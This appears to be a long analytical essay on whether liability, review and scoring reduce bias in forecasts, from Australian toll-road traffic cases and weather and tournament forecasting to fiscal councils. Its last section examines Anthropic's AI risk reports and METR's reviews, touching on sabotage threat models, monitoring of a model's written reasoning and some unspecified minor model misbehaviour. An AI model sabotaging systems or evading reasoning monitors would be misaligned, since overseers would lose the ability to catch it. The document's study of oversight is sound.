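Dimitrov and colleagues draw on a theoretical model by Goel and Thakor, in which liability can make a rating agency investigate more carefully but can also push ratings down if courts punish agencies only for ratings that prove too high.

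A standard result in statistics shows how strong the second effect can be. Suppose someone estimating a loss pays £1 for every £1,000 by which the estimate is too high, because clients go elsewhere, and £k for every £1,000 by which it is too low, because victims sue. The estimate with the lowest expected penalty is the figure that the loss has a k ÷ (k + 1) chance of not exceeding. If the two penalties are equal, k is 1 and the best estimate is the P50. If an estimate that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high, k is 9 and the best estimate is the P90. If an estimate that is too high costs three times as much as one that is too low, k is one-third and the best estimate is the P25.

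Liability can therefore reduce bias when clients press for optimistic estimates, as they did with Clem7. But it removes the bias only if the two pressures balance. Courts base damages on investors' losses, which have no particular connection to how hard a client pressed the forecaster. If the threat of damages is too small, some optimism remains, and if it is too large, it leads to the kind of padding that researchers suspected in Norway's road estimates.

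Estimators can also protect themselves in ways that have little to do with accuracy. They can withdraw when the fee no longer covers the risk, as AECOM did, present the estimate as an opinion, or surround it with disclaimers. Tillman thought that a cleverer analyst than Arup's could have reached a high forecast through judgement rather than an obvious modelling error, and might then have defended it successfully. The threat of a lawsuit gives estimators a reason to choose a method that is easy to defend, which may not be the most accurate one.

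### Compensation and evidence

Liability can compensate people who relied on an estimate, even if it does not make estimates more accurate. The 696 investors in the Clem7 case shared A$121 million, minus A$19.2 million in legal costs and a commission for the company that funded the lawsuit. Only people who had signed an agreement with that company were included, so other shareholders got nothing from this settlement.

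Lawsuits also force companies to reveal evidence that an outside reviewer might never see. Without the Clem7 case, the public would probably not know that AECOM's staff had doubts about the forecast. In the Airport Link trial, Arup's former lead forecaster admitted under cross-examination that the model treated a tolled route as cheaper because drivers paid electronically, and agreed that this was "totally and utterly absurd". A competent reviewer with access to the model could have found the error before anyone invested.

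The insurer Syncora guaranteed the financing of four toll roads connected to the Australian bank Macquarie, and later sued. Bacon reports that in 2013 a New York judge refused to dismiss the case, citing evidence that Macquarie had secretly paid its traffic forecaster, AECOM, "success fees" that gave AECOM a reason to raise its forecasts. Macquarie acknowledged the fees but said Syncora had never asked how it paid AECOM.

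Syncora dropped its case a month later as part of a settlement. The Clem7 and Airport Link cases also ended in settlements, so no judge decided what counts as reasonable grounds for a traffic forecast. According to Maurice Blackburn's *Settlement of the Rivercity class action*, Clem7's investors received their final payments in November 2016. AECOM had finished its forecast more than ten years earlier.

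## Weather forecasts and forecasting tournaments: accuracy gained from feedback and training

A weather forecaster knows by evening whether it rained, whereas nobody could check AECOM's traffic forecasts for the Clem7 tunnel until it opened years later. Weather forecasts also need no outside official's approval, and lawsuits play little part in the profession. If feedback and better methods can improve estimates without liability or gatekeeping, the improvement should be visible in weather forecasting and in the contests in forecasting world events that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began to sponsor in 2011.

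### Calibration and the Brier score

A single day's weather cannot prove a forecast of a 20 per cent chance of rain wrong, but over many such forecasts it should rain on about 20 per cent of those days. A forecaster whose probabilities match the outcomes in this way is well calibrated.

A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains one day in five, someone who forecasts 20 per cent every day is perfectly calibrated but never helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also gives credit for telling wet days from dry ones. The tournaments used this version:

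Brier score = (probability of rain − R)² + (probability of no rain − N)²

R is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and N is the reverse. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2. A 75 per cent forecast of rain scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 if it rains, and 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125 if it doesn't.

The table compares three invented forecasters over the same 100 days, 20 of them rainy. Skill is the percentage by which a forecaster improves on the score of someone who always forecasts the average chance of rain.

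| Forecasts | Average Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every day | 0.32 | 0% |
| 10% on 80 days (8 rainy), 60% on 20 days (12 rainy) | 0.24 | 25% |
| 20% on those 80 days, 60% on the other 20 | 0.256 | 20% |

The last forecaster states twice the true chance of rain on four days out of five and loses only 5 points of skill. A biased forecaster can therefore still get a respectable score, so calibration needs a separate check.

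Forecasters can expect their best Brier score, where lower is better, when they state the probability they believe. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.42 by saying so, and 0.50 by saying either 50 or 90 per cent. The Brier score penalises errors in both directions equally, whereas Australian traffic forecasters faced lawsuits only for forecasts that were too high.

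### Rain forecasts and The Weather Channel

Meteorologists often say that the useful range of weather forecasts has grown by about a day per decade, mainly through better computer models, more satellite data and faster computers. The Weather Prediction Center's *WPC Verification* lists yearly accuracy and bias scores for US rainfall forecasts from 1961 to 2020, and from 1993 onward it compares the forecasters' results with those of the computer models. Such records let meteorologists test whether a new model is better than the old one, so the benefit of scoring is hard to separate from the benefit of the models.

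Progress in forecasting the probability of rain is less obvious. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, cite an average skill of about 31 per cent for a sample of US National Weather Service forecasts published in 1977. For The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, they found skill of 36 per cent for the same day, 32 per cent for the next day and 24 per cent for two days ahead. These results cover different forecasters, places and lead times, so they cannot establish a trend.

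Bickel and Kim checked 169,163 of the company's forecasts for 42 American locations between November 2004 and January 2006. Near-term forecasts between 40 and 90 per cent were well calibrated, but low ones greatly overstated the chance of rain. When the company gave a 20 per cent chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5 per cent of the time. Across all same-day forecasts, the stated chance of rain was too high by 5 percentage points on average, and by almost 9 points in the warmer half of the year.

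A broadcaster might prefer to err in this direction, since viewers probably complain more about unexpected rain than about carrying an umbrella unnecessarily. Bickel and Kim did not investigate motives, but they suggested that the errors came from how the company produced its forecasts. Its meteorologists changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then adjusted the probability by the smallest amount that would fit the new words. Any probability below 30 per cent counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated 5 and 20 per cent as nearly the same. Bickel, Floehr and Kim, in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, also attributed the company's results to its policies and tools.

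A study of one company cannot separate the effects of its tools from those of its commercial interests. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) compared about a year of forecasts for Oklahoma City from the National Weather Service and the main local media. It found that no source was clearly best, which gives little support to the idea that commercial forecasters are generally worse.

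The Weather Channel's bias persisted even though the company could learn the outcome of every same-day forecast within hours. Its old forecasts were not publicly available, so Bickel and Kim copied them from the website every day for 14 months. Forecasters can use fast outcomes to correct themselves only if someone keeps the forecasts and compares them with what happened.

The company's meteorologists improved the forecasts overall, but they rarely changed forecasts for more than six days ahead. The computer's unedited figures for eight and nine days ahead were less accurate than giving the average chance of rain.

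### Forty-five minutes of training

The tournaments provide better evidence on methods because they included randomised experiments. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister by a certain date. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes what the winning group did in the first two years, which included 199 questions.

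In the first year, the group randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to different kinds of training and ways of working. One kind, probability training, took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for a reference class, average several estimates where they could, and watch for common errors such as overconfidence. This is close to the method Kahneman and Tversky recommended for planners in 1977.

The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of each question that stayed open at least a month.

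| | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone, year 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| In teams, year 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Working alone, year 2 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| In teams, year 2 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Forty-five minutes of training improved these scores by roughly 8 to 13 per cent, a large gain for so little time. The effect was less consistent at other points while a question was open. In the second year, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in a question's first week. Working in a team helped more than training did, and selecting the best forecasters helped most. When the group put the top 2 per cent of first-year forecasters into elite teams, those teams scored 0.19 in the same middle period of the second year.

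Mellers and colleagues report that training improved both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Trained and untrained forecasters worked under the same rules, so this is good evidence that a better method can improve estimates when accountability is held constant. Both groups received a fixed payment ($150 in the first year) regardless of accuracy. But they also saw their own scores beside a public ranking of the best 10 per cent, so the experiment cannot show how well training works on people whose forecasts nobody scores.

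### Accountability for reasoning and for accuracy

In the fourth year, the same research group tested the effect of accountability by randomly assigning 1,850 forecasters to one of three accountability schemes (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*). The forecasters first took a 90-minute training course, then answered up to 137 questions over ten months.

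Under process accountability, forecasters were judged on how they reached their conclusions. Half of their mark depended on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to evidence. The other half came from trained forecasters who rated their written reasons without seeing their names or probabilities. Under outcome accountability, forecasters were judged only on their Brier scores. A hybrid scheme weighted process and outcome equally.

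| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 |
| Process and outcome | 0.297 |
| Outcome | 0.277 |

The gap between process and outcome accountability was 0.23 standard deviations, and the gap between process accountability and the hybrid was 0.15. Both gaps are small by the usual conventions but unlikely to be due to chance. Individual forecasters held accountable for outcomes did better than those held accountable for process by only 0.018 points on the Brier score, and this advantage appeared mainly on later questions.

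Forecasters under outcome accountability received a score each time a question closed, about three times a month. Those under process accountability learned the outcomes but did not see a breakdown of their Brier scores until the season ended. Some of the gap may therefore come from faster scoring rather than the kind of accountability.

The difference was larger in a comparison with unaccountable forecasters. Their average forecast scored 0.411, against 0.282 for a similar group under outcome accountability, a gap of 0.49 standard deviations. But the unaccountable group received no feedback, so here too the difference could reflect accountability, feedback or both. Chang and colleagues also contradict themselves on whether they assigned people to this group at random.

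The unaccountable group's lack of training may not explain its poor score, because among forecasters under outcome accountability, the average forecast of the untrained was as good as that of the trained (0.269 against 0.277). This seems inconsistent with the earlier training results. Training may have made no difference here because averaging hundreds of forecasts already cancels many of the individual errors that training is meant to prevent.

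Forecasters judged on their reasoning wrote more persuasive explanations than those judged on outcomes, but their own forecasts were slightly worse. Readers changed their forecasts after 10.6 per cent of the explanations they saw from the process group, compared with 8.2 per cent for the outcome group. When readers did change their forecasts, the improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation.

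### When an expected audience improves judgement

Psychologists had long favoured process accountability. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability reduces bias only under fairly narrow conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it to an audience. They should not know the audience's views, and the audience should care about how they reached their conclusion rather than what it was.

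If people know what their audience wants to hear, the easiest response is to say it. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for reasons they were right. If neither is true, the safest preparation is to think of objections anyone might raise, which also helps them find errors. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Many of the planners and forecasters in the transport cases worked for clients or officials whose preferred answer was obvious, so the conditions under which accountability helps were missing from the start.

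The laboratory evidence was already mixed in 2011. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) lists experiments in which accountability improved the calibration of probabilities, and others in which it led people to be distracted by irrelevant details or to stick with failing investments. Much of the case for process accountability rested on a well-known result about failing investments. Later researchers tried twice to reproduce that result and found no effect of either process or outcome accountability.

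Other attempts to find benefits have also failed:

- Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, ran three experiments on the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Accountability made no difference, even in a close copy of the original study with almost twice as many participants.
- Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found what their title says.
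- *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not help on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made performance worse.

Even a real laboratory effect may not carry over to an office. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that participants in most experiments on process accountability did not know what the evaluator considered good reasoning, so they had to think broadly. Employees usually know, because their organisation has an approved procedure, and they can satisfy the evaluator by following it even when the procedure is bad.

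A large workplace experiment supports this caution. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) covered 3,266 managers who rated 17,149 employees at one company. Accountability did not measurably narrow the gap between the ratings of white and minority employees, although similar wording had changed people's choices in an online test. Performance ratings are very different from cost estimates, but this is one of very few studies of accountability to test real decisions.

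### Why fast outcomes matter

Weather forecasters and tournament volunteers quickly learn the outcomes of many forecasts. The tournament questions in Mellers and colleagues' study stayed open for 102 days on average. In the sample of weather forecasts, The Weather Channel gave a 20 per cent chance of same-day rain 4,930 times, so it should have rained about 990 times. It rained about 270 times, so the forecasts were clearly too high. Ten forecasts would have been too few to show this, because even if 20 per cent had been correct, there would have been a 38 per cent chance of rain on at most one of the ten days.

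Rare events are much harder to learn from. Suppose engineers put the yearly chance of a serious accident at a plant at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 200. If 100 such plants run for a year, there is a 61 per cent chance that none has a serious accident, in which case the estimate will look sound.

Learning the outcome quickly is also not enough when someone gains from a wrong answer. German banks found out every year which of their borrowers had defaulted, yet they still underestimated the risk where a low estimate reduced their required capital. The tournament volunteers' payment did not depend on whether, for example, Berlusconi resigned, and few of them had any other reason to prefer one answer. The tournaments therefore show what training and feedback can do for people who want to be right. Flyvbjerg also expected better methods to work for such people.

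### Whether public scoring is accountability

Tetlock and Mellers define accountability by asking who must answer to whom, for what, and with what consequences. A public ranking fits that definition, since the forecasters' reputations depend on results they cannot alter. It also resembles independent review, except that forecasts are judged mostly against outcomes instead of by a reviewer. But nobody in the tournaments could sue a bad forecaster or veto a forecast, so the results are clear evidence against any claim that removing bias requires liability or gatekeeping.

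These findings are less clear evidence against the claim that accountability removes bias if accountability includes scoring. If any comparison of forecasts with outcomes counts as accountability, the claim is almost impossible to distinguish from the view that people learn from feedback. A fair test would score two groups of forecasters in the same way, show both groups their scores, and publish only one group's. Neither tournament experiment did this.

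Scoring may be most useful where an estimator is blamed for errors in either direction. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how critics blame intelligence agencies for both missed threats and false alarms, even when the events were hard to predict. US agencies were criticized for failing to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. An agency that reacts only to the latest scandal will alternate between understating and overstating threats. Scoring a long public record of its probabilities would show whether it leans either way.

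People can also manipulate scores. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying early for services, at a cost to the company. Forecasters could raise their average by adding easy questions, or reclassify a miss as "almost right". The tournament volunteers chose which questions to answer, so Mellers and colleagues compared each person's score only with the scores of others who answered the same question.

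## What the cases show about review, liability and gatekeeping

Tournament volunteers learned to forecast better even though nobody could sue them or veto their forecasts. German banks understated their risks under supervisors who could reject their models. These two results rule out the simplest version of the claim, that bias disappears wherever, and only where, someone can penalise or reject an estimate. They don't show which kinds of accountability help, or how much of the improvement in other cases came from better methods.

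The table ranks the cases by how well researchers could identify what changed the bias, starting with the strongest evidence. Comparisons within a case, such as one audit firm's work under two sets of rules, are more reliable than marking each case as having accountability or not and looking for a pattern. The sociologist Stanley Lieberson warned against looking for such patterns in a small number of cases in *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991), because doing so assumes that a single cause decides the outcome, causes do not interact, chance plays no part and there are no measurement errors. Cost estimates meet none of these conditions.

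| Case | Method available beforehand | Accountability added | Change in bias | Change in spread | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat pollution audits | Yes | Random assignment, central pay, back-checks, pay for accuracy | Under-reporting fell by about 70% | Not reported | Strong: randomised |
| Tournament training | Yes, taught in 45 minutes | None, since everyone was already scored | Calibration improved | Better at telling likely from unlikely events | Strong: randomised |
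| German bank models | Yes | Supervisors approved models, but banks' own estimates set their capital | Estimates 22–29% lower for the same firm | Not reported | Strong: same firm, same year |
| Tournament accountability | Yes | Judged on outcomes instead of reasoning | Scores 16% better, bias not separated | Not separated | Moderate: randomised, but feedback also differed |
| Euro deficit limit | Yes | Threat of sanctions, judged partly on governments' own forecasts | More optimism among countries over the limit | Not reported | Moderate: countries differed in other ways |
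| Fiscal councils | Yes | Outside forecast or assessment | Possibly less optimism | Overall errors fell, spread not separated | Moderate: reformers may differ |
| US credit ratings | Yes | Easier lawsuits | Shift towards caution | Studies disagree about accuracy | Fairly weak: economy recovering |
| Norwegian roads | Partly | Outside re-estimate | From +13% to −11% against budget | From 21.5 to 17.2 points, possibly chance | Fairly weak: method also changed |
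| US weapons | Yes | Stricter review after 1969 | Cost growth from 74% to 37% | Fewer extreme overruns | Weak: contracts also changed |
| British transport | Yes | Funding depended on using the correction | From 38% to 5%, or about 20% to 5% for roads | No sign of a fall | Weak: method also changed, poor baseline |
| Australian toll roads | Partly | Lawsuits | Unknown | Unknown | Very weak: no later record |
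| The Weather Channel | Yes | None | No change to measure, chance of rain overstated | No change to measure | Very weak on causes |

There is little evidence that accountability reduces the spread of errors. In Norway, the spread narrowed for large projects, which had compulsory outside review, but Odeck and colleagues report that it also narrowed for road projects below 50 million kroner, which were too small for that review. The standard deviation of overruns on these smaller projects fell from 36.5 to 22.3 percentage points, while the average overrun stayed at about 11 per cent. Something other than outside review of each project must have reduced the spread for the smaller projects, and it may have done the same for the large ones.

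Estimators also misjudge how much costs will vary. *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects* cites research on Swedish planners, who did their own uncertainty analysis and expected costs to vary considerably less than they had in the past. Outside review does not seem to have solved this problem in Norway, where projects still exceed their budgets more often than they should.

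### Method, accountability, both or neither

A better method without added accountability helped tournament volunteers but made little difference to American planners, who mostly ignored their professional body's advice to use reference class forecasting. The volunteers had little reason to prefer a wrong answer, whereas some planners had projects to promote. Researchers have also tested the method on finished projects, using only information available before each one started. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* points out that these tests cover only projects that won approval. They can show how well the method would have predicted costs, but not whether a planner who wanted approval would have applied it honestly.

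Accountability changed without a new estimation method in Gujarat, the euro area, German banking, credit ratings and Australian toll roads. US weapons programs also fit this group, although the Pentagon banned a harmful type of contract as well. Bias fell sharply in Gujarat, but it was larger where German banks' estimates affected their capital and where euro governments had exceeded the deficit limit.

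Britain and Norway each changed the method and the institution at the same time, so neither country's record can be used to separate the effects of the two changes. The same is true of English roads after 2007 and of fiscal councils that brought their own forecasting models.

The small Norwegian road projects had neither outside review nor the fuller estimation process, and their average overrun did not improve. The Weather Channel also had neither a gatekeeper nor a systematic correction, and its forecasts overstated the chance of rain. These cases are equally consistent with the accountability claim and with the view that only methods matter.

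The Gujarat experiment and the German loan comparison are the only ones that isolate the effect of accountability well. The tournament comparison comes close, but forecasters judged on outcomes also received their scores sooner than the others. Italy changed only how municipalities got their auditors, but two studies of that reform disagree about its effect.

### Reviewers who estimate and reviewers who comment

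Beetsma and colleagues could not establish which type of fiscal council worked best, but indirect evidence suggests that review works better when reviewers make their own estimates. Outside estimates for Norwegian roads and US weapons came closer to final costs than the agencies' own. EU councils that only criticised governments' three-year growth forecasts had little effect on those forecasts.

The most favourable figures for councils come from Frankel and Schreger, who found that euro countries over the deficit limit were much less optimistic if they had a council that made its own budget forecasts. But in the same regressions, governments outside the euro area with deficits above 3 per cent were more optimistic two years ahead if they had such a council, by more than 4 per cent of GDP. Frankel and Schreger could not explain this. They also had to assume that each council had done the same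 work since its creation, because their source did not record changes. Their estimate varies too much between groups of countries to be a good guide to the size of the benefit.

A reviewer's estimate can also inherit the bias it is supposed to correct. *Fiscal forecast errors* (Merola and Pérez, 2013) examined deficit forecasts for 15 European countries by governments, the European Commission and the OECD, and found that the international organisations' forecasts had some of the same problems as the governments' own. Merola and Pérez suggest that the organisations' staff lacked information, looked for inside knowledge in the governments' forecasts, and picked up the political bias too. The Pentagon's estimators avoided part of this problem with the Sentinel missile by obtaining Navy data that the Air Force did not have. Reviewers therefore need their own source of information as well as independence.

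### Whose number the gatekeeper uses

Gatekeeping has the worst record where the estimator's own number determines the result. The German evidence is strong, and the euro evidence is reasonably good. Behn and colleagues found that German banks that adopted the model-based rules increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to banks that stayed under the old ones. Regulators may have intended some of that growth, since the rules were supposed to make safe lending cheaper. But the banks underestimated risk most for the firms that looked safest, so the rules also rewarded them for underestimating risk.

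Frankel and Schreger cite research on budget forecasts from 1991 to 2004 that fits this pattern. Germany, Italy, Greece and Portugal, which wanted to join the euro and later did, tended to be too optimistic. Britain and Sweden, which were not trying to join, tended to overestimate their deficits. However, Finland also tended to overestimate its deficits, even though it joined.

Gates that use someone else's number have a better record, but the evidence for this is weaker. Bias fell or stayed small under Britain's uplifts, Norway's outside estimates and Chile's expert panels, though new methods or high copper prices could explain much of this result.

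Making a gate stricter has had mixed results. Frankel and Schreger estimated that a national budget rule as strong as Britain's former "golden rule", which allowed borrowing only for investment, could remove the extra optimism that euro governments show when they exceed the deficit limit. Beetsma and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Even a gate that uses an independent estimate may fail if the gatekeeper wants the project, as the British government did with High Speed 2 and the Pentagon did with Sentinel.

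### What liability adds

There is less evidence that liability removes bias than that review or gatekeeping does. Rating agencies became more cautious and some Australian traffic forecasters left the market, but nobody has shown that the forecasts of those who stayed improved. Lawsuits are also much slower than Gujarat's back-checks, taking years rather than days.

But courts can act when the gatekeeper shares the estimator's interest in going ahead. They can also reveal concealed doubts, such as those in AECOM's emails, so liability is more useful for exposing a bad estimate than for producing an accurate one.

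### Whether the reformers were already improving

Organisations that adopt a reform may already have been getting better at estimating. Random assignment rules this out in Gujarat, and comparing loans made to the same firm in the same year largely rules it out for German banks.

For fiscal councils, the best evidence on this point comes from *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026), which studied budget forecasts in 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019. Countries created councils at different times, so researchers can compare those that had just created one with those that had not yet. Errors in growth forecasts fell within two years of a council starting work, and errors in revenue and spending forecasts fell after four to five years.

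The gains followed each council's starting date, which would not have happened if forecasts had simply been improving everywhere. Metz and colleagues think the delay reflects governments' growing concern for their reputation under continued scrutiny, but other reforms may also have taken effect in that time. Many European governments created councils after the financial crisis, when their recent errors had been unusually large and would probably have shrunk anyway. The growth result also conflicts with Beetsma and colleagues, who found no reduction in growth forecast errors in the EU.

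In Norway, the average overrun on small projects did not change, which suggests that road estimates were not becoming less biased in general. But the average estimated cost of large projects rose from 779 million kroner before the reform to 1.3 billion afterwards, at constant prices, and large projects became more common. Only one project in 1995 would have been large enough for review, compared with about four a year after 2000. The road administration may have become better at estimating large projects simply because it had more of them.

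### Which cases researchers can study

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes showed how the choice of cases can create a false pattern. Studies of a few fast-growing countries had suggested that suppressing organised labour helped poor countries grow. When Geddes looked at a wider range of developing countries, the relationship largely disappeared.

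Studies of accountability could mislead in a similar way if governments publish only the results of successful reforms. Norway's finance ministry, for example, funds most of the research on its own scheme. But many published results are unflattering, including those on bank capital, the euro deficit limit and credit ratings, so publication does not seem to favour accountability consistently.

Missing records are probably a bigger problem. *Governance regimes* reports that neither Norway nor Sweden has a formal system for learning from the costs and benefits of finished projects, and that Swedish attempts to collect final costs have been half-hearted. Researchers can measure bias only where someone has kept both the estimate and the outcome, and organisations that keep both may be better run than the rest.

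### Whether accountability needs a good method

Accountability may work only where estimators already have a good method. Auditors in Gujarat could follow a standard procedure for sampling a chimney, so they mainly needed a reason to do it properly. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility was independent too, but it had no method as reliable for forecasting productivity.

A proper test would compare estimators who have both a good method and accountability, only a good method, only accountability, or neither. The fourth year of the forecasting tournament had all of these groups except the one with training but no accountability. Forecasters judged on outcomes, whether trained or not, did far better than untrained forecasters who weren't held accountable.

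This result suggests that accountability can help without special training when people can look up evidence and learn from frequent scores. It does not extend easily to rare disasters, where an estimator may have neither. The most defensible claim is therefore that accountability gives people who would gain from a wrong number a reason to use the best method they have, but cannot supply a method that nobody has.

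### Conditions that recur

Several conditions recur in the cases where estimates improved, though only Gujarat had nearly all of them:

- Someone other than the estimator supplied the number or checked it against separate data.
- The organisation under review did not choose its reviewer.
- Errors in both directions counted against the estimator, as they did under the tournaments' scoring rule.
- Someone learned the true value soon enough to compare it with the estimate. Estimates of rare disasters, including those in AI risk reports, seldom meet this condition.
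- Someone with the power to act was likely to use the result, as Gujarat's regulator was at the dirtiest plants.

The failures also have features in common:

- Estimators could pass a threshold by reporting a better number, as euro governments and German banks did.
- The gatekeeper wanted the activity to go ahead, or could not do without the estimator, as American regulators found with the rating agencies.
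- Estimators could avoid the consequences by changing the baseline, moving to another post or leaving the market.
- The check came after the real decision, as it did for Norwegian roads that already had a place in the national plan.

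## How AI companies' risk assessments are reviewed now

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, publishes a risk report every three to six months. It does not time these reports to its product releases, so people may have used a model for weeks before they can read the company's full argument that the risks are acceptable. Any outside review usually comes even later.

### What a risk report argues

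The first of these reports, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), covers four ways AI models could contribute to a catastrophe. A model with access to important systems might sabotage them. Models might automate research so quickly that they upset the balance of power or make AI advance too fast to control. The third and fourth dangers are that models might help people produce known chemical or biological weapons, or develop new ones. For each danger, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen, what its models can do and which safeguards it has, then gives an overall judgement.

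These judgements are expressed in words rather than numbers. Anthropic called the risk from automated research "very low", the risks from sabotage and known weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new weapons low but substantially uncertain. Nobody can score such phrases the way Bickel and Kim scored rain forecasts, because "very low" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. Anthropic acknowledged that its staff had not agreed on how likely the harms from automated research were.

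Anthropic also concluded that building and releasing its models passed a "societal cost-benefit test", because doing so kept the company able to do beneficial work. It earns its money from these models, so a high estimate of the danger would have called its business into question. The company also has reasons to be candid, since a catastrophe would hurt it and its policy is to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. But railway planners also had reputations to protect, and their estimates were still too low.

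### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not automate research because it could not do the job of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's tests no longer clearly supported this. On one internal set of research tasks, the model scored 0.613, just above 0.6, the limit Anthropic had set for ruling out that a model could match an entry-level researcher. On another set, it scored at or near the maximum on most tasks. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of its own technical staff.

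The February report says that none of the 16 people surveyed thought the model had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that helps a model manage long tasks).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, began reviewing this section on 6 March. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at "none". Five of the 16 people had first given a different answer, as Anthropic had disclosed elsewhere. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no and told METR that this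 person "was clearly answering something different". METR wrote that an accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent, some only after a follow-up, and that one did not answer.

One missing answer hardly changes a survey's result, but following up only with people who gave one of the answers can bias it even if everyone is honest. Suppose 30 out of 100 employees believe that a model meets the threshold, and one in ten people on each side ticks the wrong box. Then 34 people would say yes, seven of them by mistake. If the company checks only the yes answers, it will correct those seven mistakes but miss the three believers who ticked no, and report 27 instead of 30. METR considered this a minor issue and saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone to change their mind, though it received only summaries of the conversations.

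METR was more concerned about the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people would have given the same unanimous answer whether they all put the chance at 40 per cent or at 1 per cent. The result therefore cannot support a claim that the risk is very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent, or letting people give any percentage.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the capability in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. That mistake overstates AI's usefulness, so it gives reason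 to distrust such surveys but isn't evidence that this one understated the risk.

Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out only the full automation of AI research. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction, and that this could speed up progress enough to be dangerous. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see an argument for it.

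### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the published evidence inadequate to show this. It based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the February report.

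Months of safe public use are useful evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it decided to release the model. The evidence also does little to show whether Anthropic's methods would catch a dangerous model. The survey could have produced the same reassuring result for a model that seriously worried half the staff.

On 27 April, METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review. The original dealt with the report as published, and the second took account of corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, which were to disclose the missing answer and to add that staff had considered only "modest" improvements to the scaffolding. These corrections removed one significant and one minor issue from METR's list, leaving four significant and three minor ones, including the problem with the 50 per cent option. METR (2026) told readers to rely on the original version.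 By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the February report nor the review covered.

### What METR could see and publish

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before. The company released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy, together with reviews by METR and an internal team. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions its argument depended on. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which people and software read for signs of trouble. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company looked again when METR asked for details, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

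This is the best evidence so far that review can correct an AI risk report. The first answer may have been honest, since an outsider's question was enough to expose the problem. METR's list of issues also shrank during the process, from six significant and 17 minor issues to three significant and nine minor ones, although some of the later ones were new. METR still had to accept a good deal without verifying it. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published.

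METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered the same danger for Opus 4.6. METR again read the unredacted report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it considered several of the supporting claims weak and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. As with the survey, METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks.

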